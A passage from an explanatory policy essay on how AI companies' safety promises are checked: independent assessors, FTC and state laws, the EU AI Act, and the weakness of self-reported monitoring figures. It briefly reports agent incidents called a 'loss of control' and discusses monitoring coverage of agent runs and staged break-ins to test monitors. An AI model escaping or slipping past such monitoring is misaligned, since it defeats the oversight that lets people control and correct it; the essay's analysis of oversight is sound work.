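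Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

A more basic limit, as thezvi notes, is that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will examine the quality of the alignment tests. Both are useful, and either could uncover a danger that OpenAI missed. But OpenAI could pass every assessment and still break a commitment that the assessors were not asked to examine.

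### Laws that can give a promise force

The Accord has no penalty of its own, but existing law can penalize some broken promises. US law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers. The FTC has opened an investigation of leading AI companies on those grounds, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company advertises that it monitors 99.9% of its agents' activity and knows the figure is 95%, the precise number makes the deception easier to prove. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to replace the number with a vague phrase such as "extensive monitoring".

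California's SB 53 goes further by binding companies to their own safety frameworks, though a company can still comply by promising little. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the state also adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could fill the gap in the Accord over who is qualified. California sued OpenAI the following month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no voluntary evaluator could demand.

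An Illinois law, SB 315, will require safety audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it much harder for a company to back out of an audit. But Gujarat's compulsory audits showed that a legal duty doesn't make auditors honest, so the value of the Illinois audits will depend on who chooses, pays and re-checks the auditors.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more control. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to decide to evaluate a model, and the evidence may remain confidential.

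A company can also make promises to a public official. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One obliges directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The terms are in formal documents, so OpenAI can't rewrite them as easily as its own safety policy. A percentage couldn't show whether directors considered only the mission, so an investigator would have to read the minutes and question those who attended the meetings.

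### A cheap first check or false assurance

The case for indicators is strongest when a breach is easy to see. Anyone with internet access can check whether a company published a framework, released a model without its safety results or missed a hiring deadline. Public scorecards have already exposed such failures, with little work required of anyone but their compilers. A published number also gives journalists, employees and courts something definite to dispute. A bad figure that a company reports about itself is somewhat credible, because the company had little reason to invent it.

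Supporters of embedded evaluation make a similar argument for starting with imperfect access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security-testing company, calls the METR arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people have wanted. Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily, and METR can now see problems that no outside test would reveal.

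Readers may mistake a good figure for proof of safety. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in the same article that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He warns that auditors of large systems make real findings where they have time to look, but that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams. Another difference is that regulators appoint bank examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

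Reviewers' workload is a constraint. The team that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One team member said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company could release such a review under a reassuring headline, and few readers would look up how long it took.

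A falsely reassuring figure does the most harm when someone relies on it to take a bigger risk, such as giving agents access to more systems because 99.9% of their runs are monitored. Without outside checks, a good figure shouldn't justify relaxing a safeguard, though a bad one may still justify a closer look.

To make its coverage figure more credible, a company could publish the total number of runs (10 million), the number it didn't monitor (10,000), the projects those runs belonged to and the share of staged break-ins that its monitor caught. An auditor could check the total against the chip records, compare the exemptions with managers' decisions and test the detection rate by staging more break-ins.
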